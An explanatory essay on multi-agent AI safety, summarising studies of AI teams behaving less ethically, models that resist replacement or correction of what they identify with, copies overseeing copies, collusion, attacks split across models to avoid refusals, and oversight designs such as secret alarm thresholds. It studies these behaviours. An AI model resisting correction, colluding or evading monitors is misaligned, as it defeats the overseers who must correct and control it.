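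Roles produced the largest effect. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, business tasks either as one agent or as a team with roles such as manager, specialist and reviewer. Ten of the 12 tasks were to write consulting proposals, and were based on real cases in which American regulators had punished companies. One was to propose how a bank could increase its profits, which a real lender had done through discrimination.

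The teams served the business goals better than the single agent did but followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude less well. Their proposals scored 2.92 points lower for ethics on a seven-point scale. Refusals explained only part of this gap, which was still 2.27 points without them. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' work less ethical. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended to ignore ethical problems that a single agent noticed because it saw the whole task.

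With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in the consulting tasks and in the software task about treating sepsis, but it was as large as before in the other software task, a news recommendation system. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in the GPT models they tried. Better training can therefore solve much of the problem, but developers cannot assume that a team will behave as well as its members do alone.

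### Would copies treat one another as themselves?

A fleet might also become more unified than its owner wants. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on statements about what "I" refers to. For example, some versions learned that they were their parameters, and others that they were their goals or a single running process. The statements contained no preferences or plans. Hao and Ho then asked each version about an identical copy of itself, and whether it would accept being shut down and replaced.

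| What the model learned that it is | Says the copy is itself | Accepts replacement by the copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Its parameters | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Its goals | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| This running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

Models that identified with something copies can share were mostly willing to be replaced by a copy. But they rejected proposals to replace the thing they identified with more often than the original models did. The increase was 45 percentage points for parameters, 24 for preferences and 8 for goals. A fleet of such models would let its owner shut down any one copy but might resist a correction to all of them, which is the kind most needed when all the agents share one set of goals.

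The models were also asked how to set up a more capable successor. In 96% of their answers, the original models chose a successor that follows its human operator. Versions that identified with their family, goals or preferences did so only 41–46% of the time, and about as often chose to make the successor a continuation of themselves. The questions were multiple-choice and about imaginary situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. The results show that a model's description of itself can affect its answers about being corrected, but not that a working fleet would resist correction.

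### Copies checking copies

Anthropic tried having one copy of an AI model supervise another in a small shop at its offices. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how an AI shopkeeper, Claudius, gave too many discounts, so the company added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and tripled the number of refunds. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, both agents were enthusiastic, and another employee had to tell them that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. Anthropic concluded that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model.

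A rough calculation shows why shared blind spots matter. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of errors. If three reviewers are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% (0.1³). But suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that every copy shares. Three copies would then all miss just over 5% of errors, and a thousand copies would still miss 5%.

Using a different company's model helps, but perhaps less than hoped. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve. Reviewers can also fail by not checking carefully. In one of Shen and colleagues' software tasks, an agent approved another agent's plan that maximised misinformation, although its own program had been more balanced.

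Copies can still catch slips, such as a wrong figure or a forgotten instruction, especially if they have different information from the agent they are checking. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) found that this arrangement can make a group more reliable than its members. But if the shared goals are mistaken, a copy would approve work that follows them, however carefully it checked, because it would judge the work by the same goals. Finding that kind of mistake requires a reviewer whose standards come from a different source, and correcting it requires someone with the power to stop the whole fleet.

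## What does alignment require if AI agents have different goals?

Agents with different owners can catch mistakes that every copy in a single fleet would miss. They can also seriously harm one another or everyone else, even when each does exactly what its owner wants.

Suppose two fishing companies share a lake, and each lets an AI agent set the size of its catch. Both agents are honest and obey the law, and each aims only to earn money for its own company. The table gives each company's earnings in millions of dollars.

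| | B takes a small catch | B takes a large catch |
|---|---|---|
| A takes a small catch | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 5 |
| A takes a large catch | A earns 5, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

If B takes a small catch, A earns $5 million from a large catch and $3 million from a small one. If B takes a large catch, A earns $1 million from a large catch and nothing from a small one. A large catch is better for A's owner whatever B does, and the same is true for B's owner. Both agents therefore take large catches, the fish run out, and the companies earn $2 million between them instead of the $6 million they would have earned if both had taken small catches.

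Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Aligning each agent more closely with its owner would not solve it, because neither agent has misunderstood its owner. If one company owned both, the agents would compare the totals and take small catches.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses another possible way out for agents built on the same model. Each agent could reason that the other thinks as it does and will probably make the same choice. The realistic outcomes are then 3 each or 1 each, so both should hold back. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, and it doesn't help agents that think differently from each other.

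### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but choose incompatible actions. The researchers demonstrated this with two versions of GPT-3.5 that had to make way for emergency vehicles. They trained one on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, under which drivers pull over to the left. Although each version would have driven safely among others like itself, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without this training.

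Agents are in conflict when they have different goals and their choices lead to a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. The lake is a conflict in this sense, even though nobody fights. The GovSim benchmark tested 15 language models on similar problems, in which agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

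Collusion is the opposite problem, in which agents cooperate when they should compete. Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations apparently colluded when they raised margins by 28% in markets with two sellers.

The models in the driving and GovSim experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the failure rates are weak evidence about today's agents. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another. Conflict is less likely to go away, because a smarter agent is also better at finding ways to gain at others' expense. As Hammond and colleagues point out, adults can stop children fighting, but adults still have conflicts of their own.

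### When a group has a goal of its own

A group can also pursue a goal that none of its members has. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots on a social network, each of which only tries to increase engagement or filter out unwanted posts. Together the bots might steadily push users' political views in one direction. Treating the bots as a group agent with a political goal would then help predict what the site would do next. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had clearly formed a dangerous group agent.

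Groups of AI agents can gain dangerous abilities more easily than they can gain new goals. For example, someone can split a cyberattack into harmless-looking steps and give each step to a different model, so that no model has enough information to refuse. Developers who test one model at a time would not discover this risk.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a way to tell when a group has become an agent. Under its definition, a group is one agent if its behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it pursues a single goal, and if the prediction still holds after someone changes the group's circumstances. The second condition is needed because many patterns look purposeful until conditions change.

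Their simplest example is actor-critic, a common design for learning systems. The actor chooses actions to get high scores from the critic, while the critic only tries to predict how much reward each action will bring. Suppose one action brings a reward 30% of the time and another 70% of the time. The critic learns these figures, and the actor chooses the second action. If someone then raises the first action's success rate to 90%, the critic changes its scores and the actor switches. Neither part is trying to maximise the reward, but the pair behaves just like an agent that is.

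Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. The predictions had 88.6% less error than a forecast of no change when countries adopted the median vote, but 9.3% more when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. The way a group makes decisions therefore affects how much it resembles an agent, although a random choice would be hard to predict by any method.

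The most useful result for safety would be a way to rule out group agents. Jørgensen and colleagues prove one such result, which is roughly that a group is not an agent in any interesting sense if its members never change their way of acting when the rest of the system changes. This offers little reassurance about AI agents that learn from one another or get new instructions. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their method to groups of language-model agents but have not yet done so. Investigators would need to guess what goal the group might have and vary its circumstances many times, which is far easier in a simulation than in a working economy.

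### Selection for influence

Some harms could build up slowly, without any single bad decision. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI agents. Selection requires only that agents differ, that new agents resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread more than others. Companies and armies would drive it by keeping and copying whichever agents win. If agents that bend rules or gain influence over people win slightly more often, they will become more common even if nobody wants them to.

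A small advantage is enough for such a trait to spread. Suppose 1% of agents have it, and owners copy them at a 5% higher rate in each round of replacement. The ratio of agents with the trait to agents without it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each round, so agents with the trait make up half the population after about 94 rounds. That would take less than two years if owners replaced their agents every week, compared with over 2,300 years if each round took a human generation of 25 years.

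Heylighen doubts that language models have the motives this story seems to require. Living things had to keep themselves alive, and natural selection gave them drives to survive and compete for resources. A language model produces text for people and gets its goals from their requests, so he sees no reason for it to want power. This is a fair point about how models start out. But by his own account, organisms got their drives because selection eliminated those without them, and Hendrycks argues that competition could select for similar drives in AI.

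Selection can also favour obedience, as it did when people bred tame dogs. Selection among AI agents is most dangerous when buyers can see an agent's results but not its methods. For example, a company can easily see that an agent has increased its profits, but it may not see that the agent did so by misleading customers.

### Could people lose influence without a takeover?

In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a related danger, which he called a multipolar failure. In his main example, companies hand management to AI systems one after another because automated companies grow faster. The companies increasingly trade with one another at a speed people cannot follow. Eventually they use up resources that humans need to live, such as drinkable water. No system plans this, and any company that held back would lose its business to the others.

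*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why existing institutions might not prevent such an outcome. People influence the economy and the state openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions cannot work without them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. It would have less reason to do so if its taxes came from AI companies instead.

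Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people are richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. If human incomes doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, people's share of spending would fall from nearly all to about 2%. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until some people cannot afford necessities in an apparently wealthy economy. The process would be hard to reverse because each loss of influence makes the next more likely. For example, companies that save money by replacing workers can spend some of it on lobbying against rules that would protect workers.

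In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People in real societies notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. They may do so early, because people act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause it to fail, and a widespread belief that AI will soon take people's jobs could similarly cause a political upheaval before AI can take them.

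Jedlička is right that a slide into powerlessness is not inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that AI could also shape culture and make it harder for people to organise. I think timing matters more than either side acknowledges. Workers can strike and taxpayers can protest effectively while the economy still needs them, so resistance is most likely to succeed before most of the automation happens.

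Pensioners are another reason for doubt. They do little paid work, but democracies still spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. People might similarly keep their influence through legal rights long after their labour stopped being valuable. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and the police and officials who uphold pensioners' rights are also human. Nobody has seen what happens to such rights when machines enforce them.

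### Roles, courts and audits

The usual method of alignment today is to have people rate a model's answers and use training to reinforce the better ones. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can scale to billions of agents. Their alternative, institutional alignment, relies on roles and rules that work no matter who fills the roles. A court can function with different judges and lawyers because everyone knows what those roles require.

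Evans and colleagues propose something like a constitution for high-stakes decisions, with AI systems checking one another. A labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination. An AI working for the courts could examine whether the risk assessments of a government department's AI meet constitutional standards. Private companies' systems would check the government's in return. Evans and colleagues argue that human regulators could not do this alone, and give the example of financial officials using spreadsheets to try to catch collusion between AI-assisted traders.

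The proposal addresses shared blind spots well, provided the auditor and the audited system come from different developers. But assigning an agent a role does not make it good at its job or loyal to the people it serves. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, dividing work into roles even made some teams less ethical. Human courts also depend on judges who mostly want to follow the law. Evans and colleagues want governments to give their AI systems values such as transparency and due process, which requires aligning those systems individually.

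### Patchwork AGI and its safeguards

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed plan in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They think AGI could first appear as a patchwork, a network of agents that can together do everything a human can, although no single agent can. They expect this partly because the best general model costs too much for most tasks, and a cheap specialist is often good enough. That argument is weaker if general models keep getting cheaper, though specialists could remain cheaper.

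It might not be obvious when a patchwork of agents has formed. Developers can test a single model before they release it, but there is no equivalent point for testing a network that forms as agents find one another. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep working closely together. They also propose four layers of protection around the agents.

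| Layer | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Make harmful behaviour difficult or expensive | Automatic pauses when transactions suddenly multiply |
| Baseline agent safety | Keep unreliable agents out | A shutdown mechanism that works |
| Monitoring and oversight | Find problems nobody foresaw | Human investigators with the power to intervene |
| Regulation | Hold people responsible | Liability, insurance and limits on concentrated power |

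The market rules draw heavily on finance and economics. An agent that floods a shared database with repetitive material would pay a fee, because the material makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. Agents would also leave a deposit before taking on risky work and lose it if they behaved badly. The deposit has to be large if cheating is hard to detect. If an agent gains $10,000 by cheating and overseers catch one case in five, the deposit must exceed $50,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average.

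Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that certificates will let safe agents charge more. They also propose keeping some alarm thresholds secret, since an agent that knew a threshold could stay just below it.

How well this works depends on whether agents have to use the market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies agent economies by whether people design them or they arise spontaneously, and by how easily activity passes between them and the ordinary economy. On present trends, agents will join the ordinary economy without anyone planning it. Tomašev and colleagues want controls on what passes between the two, but acknowledge that every useful connection to the outside world can also let harm out.

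They suggest that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single agent, because people can regulate transactions between agents more easily than the inner workings of one mind. This is plausible if the agents' messages mean what they appear to mean. Research on most of the safeguards is still at an early stage. In June 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) and its partners announced a $10 million funding call for research on multi-agent safety.

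### What makes human institutions work

Evans and colleagues cite the political economist Elinor Ostrom, whose 1990 book on shared resources showed that people can often avoid the tragedy at the lake without a central government or private ownership. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the common pasture than they could feed over the winter. An official fined those who broke it and kept half the money.

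In the long-lasting cases Ostrom studied, people differed little in wealth and skills, expected to go on living together, and could punish those who cheated. AI agents may meet none of these conditions.

| Condition | In a village | Among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rough equality | Nobody can ignore the others | One owner may run a million times as many agents as another |
| Repeated dealing | Families stay for generations | An agent can cheat and return under a new name |
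| Enforceable penalties | A fine hurts the person who pays it | An owner can delete a punished copy and start another |

Repeated dealing can solve the lake problem. Suppose the two agents face the same choice again and again, with the same payoffs each time, and δ is the chance of another round. Each takes small catches until the other takes a large one, and large catches after that. An agent that always cooperates expects to earn 3/(1 − δ) in total. One that cheats earns 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as well when

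3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5.

The agents therefore need at least an even chance of meeting again. If an agent can change its name after cheating, nobody will recognise it next time, and it has no more reason to cooperate than if there were only one round. Tomašev and colleagues would give every agent an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner. The owner would pay the fines and lose reputation, however many copies of the agent it deleted. I think this is the most important of their market rules, because deposits and reputations are of little use without it.

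Inequality is harder to fix. Tomašev and colleagues want to stop any agent or owner from gaining too much power within the market, but someone has to enforce that limit against the parties most able to resist it. They recognise that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture the enforcer and use its powers against everyone else. An enforcer strong enough to overrule every AI company and government would also be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even if its only purpose were to preserve a world of many agents with different goals.

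The speed of AI agents also makes them hard to oversee. At ten seconds each, one person would need 7,500 hours to read all 2.7 million messages from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project. Reading them in the 88 hours the agents needed would take about 85 people working around the clock. Human overseers would have to rely on other AI systems to choose what they see. Even people who have time to intervene may not do so. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system targeted a British plane in Iraq. According to Hammond and colleagues, its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system, and both people on board died.

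### Would a balance among AI systems protect people?

A balance of power protects those strong enough to be part of it. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria limited their rivalry partly by dividing Poland among themselves. AI systems much more capable than humans might likewise keep peace with one another through treaties, courts and audits, and still agree to take resources from people. Better cooperation among the AIs would make it easier to take those resources, as it does for the American and Chinese AIs in one ending of *AI 2027*.

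People could still benefit from the balance if some of the strong parties acted for them. A tenant with no legal training can take a landlord to court because a lawyer represents the tenant and a judge applies the law to both. In a world of AI agents, people would need their own agents to bargain and object for them, and the agents that served as judges and police would have to care about human rights. This is why institutions cannot replace alignment, and why Tomašev and colleagues require every agent to be individually aligned before it enters their market. Honest agents can report dishonest ones, but their reports will have consequences only if the honest agents are numerous or powerful enough.

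Aligning each agent individually would not be enough either, as the example of the two fishing agents shows. Developers would have to make each agent loyal to the people it serves, and governments would have to set rules that stop loyal agents from ruining one another's owners. The rules need to be in place early, while human workers, voters and soldiers can still refuse to cooperate with anyone who breaks them.
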